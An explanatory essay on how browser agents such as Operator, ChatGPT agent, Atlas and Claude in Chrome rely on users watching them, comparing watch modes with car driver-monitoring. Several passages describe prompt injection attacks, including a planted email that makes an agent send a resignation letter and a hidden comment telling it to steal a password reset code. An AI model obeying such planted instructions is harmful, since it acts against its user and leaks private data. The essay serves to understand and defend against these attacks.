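# Watch modes for browser agents and the limits of human vigilance

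## What a user is asked to do when supervising a browser agent

A browser agent is an AI system that carries out a task for a user by reading web pages, clicking, typing and navigating. For example, if a user asks it to order a week's groceries, the agent opens the shop's site, searches for the items, fills the basket and goes to the checkout. OpenAI released a browser agent called Operator in January 2025. According to the *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety report that accompanied the release, the model works from screenshots of the page and moves a cursor or presses keys as a person would. OpenAI later put the same kind of agent into ChatGPT agent and its own web browser, ChatGPT Atlas, but has since closed all three products. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*, reported that Atlas would shut on 9 August 2026 and that its agentic browsing would move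 into a ChatGPT desktop app. Anthropic offers Claude in Chrome, which runs its Claude model as an agent inside Google's browser.

OpenAI's three products had a watch mode, which pauses the agent on sensitive sites when the user becomes inactive or leaves the page. The design is based on the assumption that a user who is present will notice a wrong action and stop it. Psychologists and engineers were testing versions of that assumption on radar operators, pilots and drivers long before browser agents existed.

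### Acting inside the user's accounts

A browser agent that misreads a request may send an email, where a search engine would only return bad results, because the agent can act in the user's accounts. Most people's browsers are logged in to a mail provider, a bank and perhaps an employer's systems, and an agent that works in such a browser can use all of them. Claude in Chrome reads, types, clicks and fills in forms "using your existing logins", according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*. Operator and ChatGPT agent ran in a separate browser on a remote computer, so the user had to log in to each site there first, but the agent could then act in those accounts too.

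OpenAI gave Atlas users a logged-out mode, in which the agent had no access to their accounts. *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (Willison, 2025) quotes and annotates a post in which Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, recommended this mode for any task that did not need an account. Logging out removes much of the danger, but it also removes much of the agent's usefulness. A logged-out agent can compare prices, for example, but it cannot answer the user's mail.

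### Mistakes and prompt injection

Part of a supervisor's job is to catch the agent's own mistakes. Before adding safeguards, OpenAI ran Operator's model on 100 tasks of the kind it expected from users, such as purchases and email management, and found 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight of them within minutes. OpenAI judged the other five irreversible to some degree or possibly severe: the model sent an email to the wrong recipient, twice removed email labels in bulk, set a medication reminder for the wrong date and ordered the wrong item from a food delivery service. Models have improved a lot since January 2025, so the error rate is out of date, but the list is still a fair guide to what a supervisor has to look for, which is mostly small, dull errors.

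The other failure is prompt injection, in which instructions planted in content the agent reads, such as a web page or email, make it act against its user's wishes. This is possible because the model receives both the user's request and the text of a web page as input, and can follow instructions in the page as if they came from the user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an example that an automated attacker found during OpenAI's own testing. The attacker puts an email in the user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent comes across the email, follows the planted instructions and resigns on the user's behalf instead of writing the reply.

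Mistakes and injections look different to a supervisor. A mistake usually has some visible link to the request, like a wrong date or a wrong dish. The user may never see the cause of an injection, because an attacker can hide the text in what OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) calls "invisible elements or metadata". The resulting action does appear on the screen, but its first steps may resemble the task. Someone who expects an out-of-office message will not find it odd that the agent opens the mailbox and begins to type.

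Prompt injection is more dangerous when the user is logged in to accounts, because an agent can carry private information from one site to another. Browsers enforce the same-origin policy, which prevents one website from reading or changing another, so a malicious page open beside a bank's page can't reach the bank's content. An agent that can read and type into both pages can get around this protection. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) tested seven browsers with built-in agents in early 2026 and demonstrated a full attack on Atlas. The malicious page embedded a second site in a frame and carried hidden instructions. When the user asked for a summary of the page, the agent included the frame's private content and entered the summary into a form, which then submitted itself to the attacker. Three other products, including Claude in Chrome, met the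 preconditions for such an attack, though it would still need a successful injection. The paper concludes that in these browsers the same-origin policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

That resistance has grown. On its current test, which uses attacks from professional testers, Anthropic reports that 3.8% of the attacks that reached Claude Opus 5 succeeded without further safeguards, compared with 17.6% for the older Opus 4.5. With Anthropic's automated checks running, none succeeded against Opus 5 and 0.3% succeeded against another model, Fable 5. OpenAI still expects that prompt injection will probably never be fully "solved". So the person supervising a current agent is watching for something that rarely happens and that an attacker may have designed to go unnoticed.

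### Watching, confirming and taking over

Products give their users three different jobs, which are easily lumped together as "oversight". OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) lists them as separate safeguards.

Watching means following the agent continuously. On sites such as email and financial services, OpenAI required close supervision so that users could "directly catch any potential mistakes". The user has to keep comparing the agent's pages and clicks with the original request and decide, without being prompted, whether something is wrong.

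Confirming means approving one action or plan before the agent carries it out. In an example from the system card, the user asks Operator to delete all the emails under one label. The agent selects them, says it is about to delete them and asks whether to proceed. The user is told when a decision is needed and what the action is, and can take as long as they like to answer. Confirmation can fail if the agent doesn't ask about an action that needs approval, or if the user clicks yes without reading the question. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, warn of "meaningless rubber stamping" by users who have stopped paying attention.

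In a takeover, the user operates the browser directly. Operator handed over control when a site required a password, payment details or a CAPTCHA, a small puzzle meant to keep out automated visitors. During these handovers, the user has no agent actions to check. A user can also take control without being asked, or press the stop button. Watching prevents harm only if the user intervenes in one of these ways after noticing an error.

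*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate computers, lists step confirmation, the preview of a whole plan, and interruption, pausing or takeover as separate mechanisms. Feng and colleagues sort agents by the role left to the user, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. They class OpenAI's Operator as an agent for collaborators because its user can take control at any time. An observer can only read activity logs and press an emergency off-switch. Watch mode doesn't fit neatly into one of these roles, because the user has a collaborator's controls but does an observer's work for most of the session.

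A product can also ask users to watch the agent without making them do so. Claude in Chrome approves most actions itself after an automated check of each one against the user's request. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* still tells users to stay alert, and to stop the task immediately if Claude turns to unrelated topics, opens unexpected websites or requests sensitive information.

### Five conditions for preventing harm

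Watch mode prevents a harmful action only if all of the following hold:

1. It switches on for the site where the action is about to happen.
2. The user is present, at the screen with the page open.
3. The user is attending to what the agent does.
4. The user recognises the action as wrong.
5. The user stops the agent before the action takes effect.

Watch mode may not be active when an agent makes a serious error. Of the five serious errors in OpenAI's test, three happened in email, where Operator's watch mode applied, but the food order probably fell outside it. Watch mode may also fail to start where one would expect it. When Willison tried Atlas on GitHub, a site for hosting software code, and on an online bank, the agent kept navigating after Willison switched to another application. This was one person's trial on two sites within days of the launch, so it does not establish how often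 watch mode failed to start.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, give a comparable list for human oversight in general. The overseer must have the relevant information, detect it, interpret it correctly and be able to act, and a workable intervention must exist. Their list assumes that an overseer is already in place, since they define oversight as a deliberate activity and call for people with an assigned role and training. The user of a browser agent is usually a customer with no such role or training, who may have delegated the task in order to do something else. The list here therefore needs separate entries for presence and attention.

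The chance that watching prevents the harm is the product of five probabilities, each conditional on the steps before it:

P(prevented) = P(on) × P(present | on) × P(attending | on, present) × P(recognised | on, present, attending) × P(stopped in time | on, present, attending, recognised)

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose, for illustration, that each step succeeds 90% of the time. The product is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 59%, so roughly four in ten harmful actions get through even though each step usually works. A flawless presence check would raise the second figure to 100% and the product to about 66%. If instead the user recognises only half of the wrong actions and the other four figures stay at 90%, the product falls to about 33%. The product cannot exceed its smallest factor, which limits what a designer can gain by perfecting the steps that software can easily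 measure.

The conditions inside the brackets matter as much as the multiplication. If a user's attention tends to be lower when the harmful action comes, their average attention over an hour is the wrong value for the third term. The timing of the agent's mistakes is a matter of chance, but an attacker using prompt injection has some influence over when the harmful action comes.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

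Recognising a wrong action is a judgement under uncertainty, and psychologists analyse such judgements with signal detection theory. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who oversee AI.

In an invented example, a user watches an agent send 200 email replies, 10 of which have a serious fault such as a wrong recipient. For each reply, the user either stops the agent or lets it continue. Stopping a faulty reply is a hit, and letting it go out is a miss. Stopping a sound reply is a false alarm, and letting it go out is a correct rejection. If the user stops 8 of the 10 faulty replies and 19 of the 190 sound ones, the hit rate is 80% and the false-alarm rate is 10%.

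The theory, as *Beyond detection rate* presents it for research on sustained attention, places every event on a single scale of evidence. Faulty replies look more suspicious on average than sound ones, but the two groups overlap: some faulty replies look harmless and some sound ones look strange. The observer reports a problem whenever the evidence passes a certain point. Two quantities then describe the observer. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well the observer can tell a real problem from normal activity, which corresponds to the distance between the two groups. The response criterion, written c, is how much evidence the observer needs before reporting a problem. *Mistaking imagination for reality*, a study of mental imagery and perception, uses the standard formulas:

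d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −0.5 × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve. For example, 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes about 0.84 and 10% becomes about −1.28. For the user in the example, d′ is about 2.1 and c is about 0.2. A higher c means the observer is more reluctant to report a signal.

A second user watching the same 200 replies might stop only 5 of the faulty ones and 3 of the sound ones. This user's d′ is also about 2.1, but c is about 1.1. The two users can tell sound replies from faulty ones equally well, but the second wants more evidence before interrupting. The second user judges 192 of the 200 replies correctly (96%), while the first judges only 179 correctly (about 90%). When faults are rare, a user can be right more often by interrupting less, even if that lets half the faults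 through.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models that oversee recommendations and accept or reject them, points out that an accuracy score cannot separate sensitivity from criterion, although the two call for opposite design changes. The same applies to a person watching a browser agent. If the user has trouble telling wrong actions from right ones (low sensitivity), that is a reason to make wrong actions easier to see, for instance by showing the recipient's address in large type. If the user needs strong evidence before stopping the agent (a high criterion), that is a reason to make stopping easier, so that a user with a vague doubt will pause the agent and look. Time spent on the task and the rarity of errors can shift either one.

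Signal detection also corresponds loosely to the five conditions. In an experiment that counts how many wrong actions people stop, a miss may come from inattention, misjudgement or a slow response. The hit rate therefore combines the last three factors of the product, and multiplying it by a separate figure for attention would count lapses of attention twice.

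## Watch mode in OpenAI's products and approvals in Claude in Chrome

OpenAI changed the rule for switching on watch mode from one product to the next, and it also changed what counted as leaving.

### Operator

OpenAI applied watch mode to email because Operator might accidentally share sensitive information there. Watch mode also covered financial services, but OpenAI had trained Operator to decline banking transactions, so users on a bank's site were presumably supervising smaller tasks, such as looking up a past payment.

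If a user asked Operator to find and answer a message in Gmail, Operator worked only while the user stayed on the Operator page and remained active. Otherwise it paused, and the user could resume the task after returning to the page. The warning shown in OpenAI's system card included the address mail.google.com, a note that the site handles sensitive data, a suggestion to enlarge the view of Operator's browser, and two buttons, "Keep paused" and "Monitor task".

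OpenAI did not specify in the system card how long a user could sit still before Operator treated them as inactive, or which signals it used to decide. This matters because someone watching closely has no reason to touch the mouse.

Watch mode also limited a convenience that OpenAI advertised. Users could run several Operator tasks at once in separate conversations, such as ordering a mug on Etsy while booking a campsite. But if one task was in a mailbox, switching to the other conversation meant leaving the page, which would have paused the email task.

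### ChatGPT agent

In July 2025 OpenAI moved Operator's abilities into ChatGPT agent, which could also run code, read pages through a text-based browser and fetch data from connected services such as Google Drive. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), watch mode switched on when the agent used its visual browser in a sensitive context, such as a logged-in email or banking account, and stayed on for the rest of the run. The agent paused if the user became inactive or left the conversation.

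If watch mode stays on for the rest of a run, the user has to be present even after the agent leaves a sensitive site. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* gives an example in which a user asks the agent to find a restaurant for a group dinner by checking their calendar and recent emails. While reading about restaurants, the agent comes across a malicious comment with instructions to fetch a password reset code from Gmail and send it to another website. If watch mode applies only on the mail site, it is on while the agent opens Gmail but off when the agent enters the code on the attacker's site, which is the step that does the damage. OpenAI described Operator's watch mode only in terms of websites, so Operator probably had this gap.

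Another gap was that OpenAI's rule mentioned only the visual browser, while ChatGPT agent could also read a user's Gmail through a direct connection. As OpenAI described the rule, reading mail that way would not have turned on watch mode.

The rule also fitted badly with scheduling. Users could set a finished task to repeat every day, week or month so that nobody had to be there to start it. But if the task had to open a logged-in mailbox in the visual browser, it would have paused each time unless the user was in the conversation. OpenAI wrote that watch mode applied "at launch" and that it might revisit the decision as it improved other safeguards and learned from how people used the product.

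### Atlas

Atlas, released in October 2025, put the agent into people's everyday browser. OpenAI promised in *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) that the agent would pause "to ensure you're watching" on specific sensitive sites such as financial institutions. Stuckey, the security chief whose post Willison annotated, added that Atlas would alert the user that the site was sensitive and pause the agent if the user moved away from the tab.

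Neither description mentions inactivity, which had been a separate reason for a pause in Operator and ChatGPT agent. If Atlas checked only whether the tab was in front, a user could leave the computer without causing a pause. Neither description gives email as an example, although Atlas's watch mode may still have covered it. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas* release notes, in February 2026 the company made the agent more persistent at tedious work such as going through hundreds of emails for action items. If watch mode applied to email in Atlas, the user had to keep that tab in front for the entire job.

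When Atlas came out, Willison wrote that its main defence against prompt injection seemed to be expecting users to watch the agent carefully at all times. After reading Stuckey's post on 22 October, Willison tried Atlas on GitHub and a bank's site and concluded that neither had triggered watch mode.

This result may mean that OpenAI left the two sites off its list. That is plausible for GitHub but would be strange for a bank, since financial institutions were OpenAI's own example. Or the bank may have been on the list and Atlas failed to recognise it. Watch mode may also have been running without the test revealing it. Willison switched to another application, which doesn't change the active tab inside Atlas, so a check of the active tab might not have registered the switch. But Stuckey also described an alert, and Willison reports none, which weakens this explanation.

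Under the first two explanations, a bank customer who had read OpenAI's description would have relied on a safeguard that wasn't there. Under the third, the safeguard was there but required less of the user than "watching" suggests. Willison thought the idea of watch mode was reasonable in theory and compared it to a car that requires the driver's hands on the wheel, but he wanted to see it working before counting it as a meaningful protection.

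OpenAI's launch post for Atlas ended by looking forward to a web where people "delegate the routine and stay focused on what matters most". But watch mode required people to supervise the agent on the sites where many of them have the most routine work to delegate.

### Speed bumps for attackers

OpenAI meant watch mode mainly for catching the agent's mistakes, and made more modest claims about its use against prompt injection. The Operator system card described confirmations, watch mode and refusals as "speed bumps for potential attackers", meaning obstacles that slow an attack without reliably stopping it. Watch mode slows an attack by requiring the user to be at the page, where they might notice the injected action.

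The main defence was a prompt injection monitor, a separate model that checks the current screenshot and pauses the agent if it detects something suspicious. In a May 2025 addendum on a new version of Operator built on its o3 model, OpenAI (2025) called the monitor the "primary layer of defense" and put watch mode among the base layers.

In the ChatGPT agent card, OpenAI listed watch mode as a safeguard against three risks: prompt injection, mistakes by the agent (including failing to ask for confirmation), and users who request harmful tasks. The third is odd, because a user who wants the harmful result has no reason to stop the agent. OpenAI does not explain the choice, but perhaps it reasoned that someone who has to stay at the screen can't run such tasks in bulk.

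OpenAI's published tests give some idea of how many attacks got past the model, leaving these outer layers to catch them. For Operator, OpenAI collected 31 prompt injection scenarios that had worked on some earlier version of the model. The model was susceptible to 62% of them with no safeguards, 47% when OpenAI only added instructions to its prompt, and 23% in its final form. The o3 version was susceptible to 20%. Because OpenAI chose scenarios that had already succeeded, these figures are a poor guide to how often an ordinary user would have met a successful attack.

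OpenAI reviewed the remaining failures by hand and judged only one truly concerning. The monitor caught that one, and OpenAI added that watch mode covered it too. "Covered" here can only mean that watch mode would have been on. The evaluation had no users, so it didn't test whether they would have spotted the attack.

For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI reported the reverse measure, the share of attacks that the model resisted, so higher is better. On synthetic examples in the text-based browser, the model ignored 99.5% of the attempts. The visual browser, where watch mode applied, was harder:

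| Test in the visual browser | Operator (GPT-4o) | Operator (o3) | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring irrelevant instructions | 82% | 89% | 95% |
| Not leaking data already in the conversation | 75% | 80% | 78% |
| Not fetching private data in order to leak it | 58% | 75% | 67% |

ChatGPT agent was better than both versions of Operator at ignoring stray instructions, but worse than the o3 version on both kinds of data theft. It failed on a third of the attacks that required it to fetch the data. OpenAI based these tests on attacks its testers found, and it measured the model alone, without monitors, confirmations or a watching user. The numbers are more than a year old, and current models resist far more attacks. Still, in July 2025 a user in watch mode was a safeguard against a model that could be tricked into stealing their data.

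OpenAI also measured some of the other layers. The monitor caught all but one of 77 injection attempts, and the original Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that needed it. But OpenAI gave no figure for watch mode in the Operator card, the addendum or the safeguard evaluations in the ChatGPT agent card. Measuring how many wrong actions users stop would have required an experiment with people, which is slower and more expensive than running a model on a test set. Someone could check whether the mode switches on without such an experiment, by opening a few hundred bank and mail sites and counting the warnings, but OpenAI published no such count.

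### Leaving watch mode to developers

From March 2025, developers could build their own agents on Operator's model, but they received a warning signal and had to build the watch mode themselves. Microsoft's *Computer Use (preview) in Azure OpenAI* documents the mechanism for customers who used the model through Microsoft's cloud. The model picks an action such as a click, and the developer's program carries it out and sends back a screenshot. The program can also send the address of the current web page. If the address belongs to a sensitive site, the system attaches a warning to the next action, and the program has to acknowledge it before the agent can continue.

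Microsoft told developers to make sure at this point that a user was actively monitoring the agent. It let them choose the method but suggested collecting "user impression data", a record of the user's engagement with the site. That would be a presence check similar to OpenAI's.

Microsoft's sample program prints the warning, asks "Do you want to proceed?" and waits for a yes or no. This is a confirmation, since a user who types "y" can walk away until another warning appears. If the program fails to read the page's address, it continues anyway, and the check for sensitive sites has no address to check. A developer who copied the sample would have had a weaker safeguard than watch mode while believing they had followed the guidance.

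OpenAI has since replaced the preview tool. *Computer use*, OpenAI's guide to the new tool, advises developers to let the agent do as much safe work as it can and to ask the user immediately before a risky action. Sending a message, deleting data and confirming a payment each require a fresh approval. OpenAI counts typing sensitive data into a form as sending it to someone else, so that also requires approval unless the user has already approved that specific use. The user has to take over for the final step of a password change. The guide recommends keeping a human in the loop for work in logged-in accounts, but it doesn't include a watch mode or an equivalent of the sensitive-site warning.

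### Claude in Chrome

When Anthropic began testing its Chrome extension in August 2025 with 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan, it blocked sites with financial, adult or pirated content by default, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s new Claude extension runs in Google Chrome*. Claude also asked for permission before risky actions such as sharing personal data.

OpenAI let its agent onto a bank's site and required the user to watch, while Anthropic kept its agent off the site. A block does not depend on anyone's attention, but like watch mode's trigger, it depends on the software recognising the site. It also prevents all useful tasks there as well as harmful ones. Anthropic still blocks some categories of site. Anthropic's *Using Claude in Chrome safely* tells users that Claude cannot access "sensitive, high-risk sites", including adult sites.

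On other sites, the user chooses when Claude has to ask for approval. Anthropic's *Claude for Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes. In "Manually approve", formerly "Ask before acting", Claude pauses before each action and the user clicks Allow or Deny. In "Automatically approve", Claude keeps working while an automated check reviews each action, blocks anything it flags as unsafe and pauses to ask the user when needed. In "Skip all approvals", formerly "Act without asking", Claude does not pause and nothing checks its actions. Anthropic recommends this last mode only when the user completely trusts every site, file and app involved in the task.

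None of these modes checks whether the user is at the screen. In Manual, Claude stops at the next action and waits, so the user's absence halts the task much as it does in watch mode. Unlike in watch mode, a user who is present has to answer a question about every action and doesn't have to spot problems unprompted. In Auto, Claude continues without the user until the automated check blocks something or prompts the user. In Skip, Claude continues whether or not the user is there.

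Auto is the default in the extension's side panel. According to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome*, the panel keeps a change of mode for future sessions, so a user who picks Skip for one harmless task will start the next session in Skip unless they change it back. Anthropic recommends the panel for, among other things, walking through a task step by step "while you watch", but watching is optional and Claude works the same without it.

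Anthropic made Auto the default, so it relies on software for a job that OpenAI gave to the user on sensitive sites. This would have been hard to defend at the time of the pilot, when Anthropic's safeguards had only reduced the success rate of prompt injection attacks from 23.6% to 11.2%. For the more recent Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reports a rate below 0.08% in internal testing that combines attack techniques known to work. The two tests probably differ, so the figures can't show the exact improvement, but the choice of attacks alone can't explain a gap of more than a hundredfold. The automated check can see the latest screenshot, and Anthropic can keep a copy, so the user gives up some privacy in exchange for not having to watch.

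### Working while the user is away

OpenAI has closed its watch-mode products and moved in a similar direction. It now sends former users of ChatGPT agent to ChatGPT Work, its product for longer tasks. The old agent's help page still lists watch mode among the safeguards.

ChatGPT Work has a cloud browser, which runs on a remote computer as Operator's did. When it launched in July 2026, it could keep working after the user left the conversation, but it worked only on public pages, according to the original version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. It could not sign in or pay for anything, and it stopped if a site required either. Leaving it unattended was therefore less risky, because the agent could not get into the user's accounts on those sites.

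On 25 August OpenAI added sign-in and wrote in its *ChatGPT — Release Notes* that users could "hand off a task and step away while it keeps working". The examples include filling out passport renewal forms and checking the cost of X-rays on an insurance portal. The agent can now be inside a user's account while the user is away and their computer is off. OpenAI had designed watch mode to prevent this on sensitive sites. It is not clear whether an insurance portal would have counted as sensitive under the old rules, but it holds information at least as private as that in most inboxes.

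The current version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes the safeguards that apply instead. By default, the agent asks before it visits a new website. The user can choose to have ChatGPT review the address and ask only if it looks unsafe, or can allow every site, which OpenAI advises against. When a site requires a login, an additional model checks the request for signs of phishing, and the user enters the password in a form that the agent can't read. The agent then stays signed in for later tasks until the session expires or the user clears it. Under every site-access setting, the agent is supposed to ask for confirmation before any action that is hard to reverse or creates a financial, legal or other commitment.

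OpenAI's release notes and help page don't explain why it left watch mode out. One obvious reason is that a browser meant to work after users have turned off their devices can't also require them to be on the page. OpenAI had also said in 2025 that it might revisit watch mode as other safeguards improved, and some have. On 3 September 2026 it introduced monitoring with its GPT-6 Astra model for cases where an agent may have misinterpreted its instructions, which can pause or stop the conversation for the user to review. This monitoring targets ordinary mistakes, which were the original reason for having the user watch.

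Users can still follow the agent in the ChatGPT desktop app, whose built-in browser shows the user and ChatGPT the same page. According to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, ChatGPT asks before using a new website there unless the user has chosen a more permissive setting. OpenAI does not describe any pause when the user looks away. For tasks that need existing logins, it directs users to a Chrome extension that works in their own browser profile, much as Atlas worked in its own signed-in sessions.

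OpenAI's newest safeguard covers payments. According to *Mga note ng pag-release*, the Filipino edition of its release notes, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026 for Pro subscribers in the United States. An agent can find a product and take it to the checkout, but before it pays, the user reviews the merchant, items, total and card, and authorises the purchase with a fingerprint or face scan. The scan is good evidence that the right person is present at the time of payment, but it doesn't require that person to have seen any of the steps by which the agent chose the shop or filled the basket.

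## Presence and attention: what an active tab or a hand on the wheel can prove

A watch mode needs a presence check, a test that uses signals a computer can detect to determine whether the user is still supervising. Atlas checked for an active tab, and Operator and ChatGPT agent also paused when the user became inactive. Cars that help with steering check the driver with a sensor in the wheel, a camera pointed at the driver's face, or both.

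People can easily read more into a passed check than it can show. Suppose a user has asked an agent to answer their mail. They may be at the computer, looking at the agent's page, paying attention to what the agent is doing, or understanding what they see, for example that the reply on the screen will go to the whole company. These can occur in many combinations. Someone can stare at a page while thinking about something else, and someone who knows exactly where an agent tends to go wrong can be looking at their phone when it does.

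Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) note in *Finding windows of opportunity*, a study of Tesla drivers, that no technology on the market can determine what a driver is thinking, so a car has to infer engagement from where the driver's hands or eyes are. A browser also has to infer engagement from behaviour, usually with less evidence than a car has.

### An active tab

A browser can detect whether a tab is the active one in its window, whether that window has keyboard focus, and when the user last moved the mouse or pressed a key.

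If a user leaves the agent's tab in front and picks up the phone, a check of the active tab lets the agent carry on for the whole call, because nothing on the computer has changed. An inactivity timer would eventually pause the agent, but it would also do so when the user was only reading.

A second monitor makes an active-tab check less reliable. A user can leave the agent's window open on one screen and write a report on the other. The check passes because the agent's tab is still the front tab of its window, even if the user doesn't look at it for half an hour. If the check also requires the agent's window to have keyboard focus, it fails a user who watches the agent on one screen while taking notes about it on the other.

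A user can also look at the right page but the wrong part of it. For example, a user might read an agent's draft reply for tone and miss a mistake in the address line. An active tab, keyboard focus, scrolling, and even webcam footage of the user's eyes on the screen would not reveal that. Operator's warning only suggested enlarging the view of the agent's browser, so a user could presumably pass the check with the view too small to read an address.

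Other presence checks make the same two errors, passing people who are not supervising and failing people who are:

| What the check registers | Who can pass without supervising | Who can fail while supervising |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's tab is in front | A user on the phone | A user who opens another tab to look up the correct address |
| Recent use of mouse or keyboard | A user who nudges the mouse now and then | A user reading with their hands in their lap |
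| Turning force on the steering wheel | A driver who nudges the wheel with a knee | A driver who holds the wheel still |
| Contact with a touch-sensitive wheel | A driver with one hand on the wheel and a phone in the other | A driver who watches the road with their hands off the wheel |
| Direction of the eyes or head, by camera | A driver who looks ahead and daydreams | A driver whose sunglasses hide their eyes |

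### Hands on the wheel

Carmakers have dealt with this problem for longer than developers of browser agents. Systems such as Tesla's Autopilot and Volvo's Pilot Assist keep the car in its lane and at a distance from the car ahead, but the driver must watch the road and take over when the system can't handle a situation. Engineers call this partial automation, or Level 2.

For years Tesla judged the driver's engagement by steering torque, the turning force on the wheel. A hand resting on the wheel tends to pull it slightly to one side, and a sensor detects this. Tesla treated the force as a sign of a hand on the wheel, and the hand as a sign of attention. Both steps can fail, because a driver can hold the wheel without turning it, or steer while looking away from the road.

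The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined this method after a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, in 2018. Walter Huang was driving a Tesla Model X on Autopilot when it hit a safety barrier at about 70 mph. The car detected no hands on the wheel in the six seconds before the crash, and investigators found no sign of braking or evasive action, according to Insurance Journal's *Safety Probe Finds Tesla Driver Killed in Crash Reported Prior Autopilot Problems* (2020). A strategy game had been active on Huang's phone during the commute.

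On earlier trips, Autopilot had steered toward the same area between the highway and a ramp, and data from the car showed that Huang had corrected it. He knew about the fault at that spot but was probably looking at something else when it recurred.

The NTSB attributed the crash to Autopilot's limitations, Huang's overreliance on it and distraction, probably by the game. It also found that Tesla's ineffective driver monitoring had contributed, CollisionWeek (2020) reported. The board objected to torque as a stand-in for attention and wrote that the monitoring "facilitated the driver's complacency", according to The Nation Thailand's *Deadly Tesla crash tied to technology and human failures, NTSB says*. It also faulted the timing of the warnings, as The Truth About Cars' *NTSB* (2020) noted. In the final seconds the sensor correctly registered no hands on the wheel, but Autopilot kept driving.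 A watch mode with an inactivity timer has a similar weakness, because the agent can keep acting until the timer runs out.

### The Autopilot recall

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, came to a similar view from a much larger set of crashes. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) summarises its investigation of 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. The agency set aside 489 for reasons such as missing data, another vehicle being at fault or Autopilot being off. Of the remaining 467 crashes, 211 were frontal collisions that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or make less severe. The agency also identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role.

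NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's checks on the driver were too weak for a system that encouraged confidence by doing much of the driving and being easy to switch on. The crash counts are good evidence that the checks let many inattentive drivers carry on, but they don't show whether Autopilot made these drivers less safe overall, because they include no comparison with similar driving without it.

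On 12 December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars (recall 23V-838), nearly all of those it had sold in the United States. Tesla wrote in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) that it did not agree with the agency's analysis but would recall the cars voluntarily to resolve the investigation. The remedy was a software update that added controls and alerts.

In April 2024 NHTSA closed the investigation and opened an inquiry into whether the remedy worked. In documents quoted in Axios' *U.S. safety regulators investigate Tesla's autopilot recall* (2024), the regulator noted that part of the remedy required the owner to opt in and that a driver could easily reverse it. According to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024), cars that had received the update had been in at least 20 crashes. NHTSA also ran its own tests with the cabin camera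 covered and could not find any difference in when warnings began between cars with the update and cars without it. Any earlier warnings the update produced therefore seem to have depended on the camera.

### Cameras

A camera comes closer to measuring attention than a torque sensor does, because it can register where the driver's head or eyes are pointing. Carmakers have been slow to make good use of it. In March 2024 the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) published its first ratings of the safeguards in partial automation. Of the 14 systems rated, only Lexus's Teammate was adequate. Systems from General Motors and Nissan were marginal, and the other 11 were poor (Fortune, 2024). In IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, Mueller, who led the programme, said that many vehicles did not adequately monitor whether the driver was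 looking at the road or prepared to take control.

Tesla did not use its cabin camera to monitor drivers' attention in the early 2020s. The company now tracks eyes, head movement and steering input, according to *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026). Owners have defeated the system with sunglasses, doll heads and photographs of themselves propped in front of the lens. NBC News found 43 videos of people who appeared to be asleep or otherwise distracted at the wheel of a Tesla, 17 of them from 2026, but videos that people choose to post don't show how common this is. One owner explained sleeping at the wheel by saying, "As it's gotten better, the taboo has fallen away."

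The videos prompted Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, to write to the US transportation secretary in September 2026. He asked whether NHTSA had evaluated Tesla's safeguards with the camera obstructed or the driver wearing sunglasses or a hat. NHTSA was already investigating Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable system, which still requires constant supervision. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) describes two probes. One, opened in October 2025, covers 2.9 million cars and follows more than 50 reports of traffic violations and a series of crashes. The other covers 3.2 million cars and was escalated in March 2026 over concern that the system may fail to detect problems or warn drivers in poor visibility. Both seem to be mainly about how the car drives and when it warns the driver, and less about how it monitors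 the driver.

European regulators have been more willing to accept the system. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved the supervised version of Full Self-Driving in April 2026 under a United Nations regulation for driver assistance, and five more EU countries accepted its certificate. Drivers there have to complete a tutorial and pass a quiz before they can switch the system on. The quiz is meant to test understanding as well as presence, but drivers take it only once.

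### How drivers adapt to reminders

If a driver fails a presence check, the car issues a reminder, and over time drivers learn how the reminders work. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published two studies of this in September 2024.

Mueller and colleagues lent Tesla Model 3s to 14 people who had never used partial automation and filmed them for a month. At the time, Autopilot detected the driver's hands only by torque on the steering wheel. It first showed a silent reminder on the central display for up to 15 seconds. If the driver did nothing, it added tones, then slowed the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. The drivers covered 12,161 miles on Autopilot and set off 3,858 reminders.

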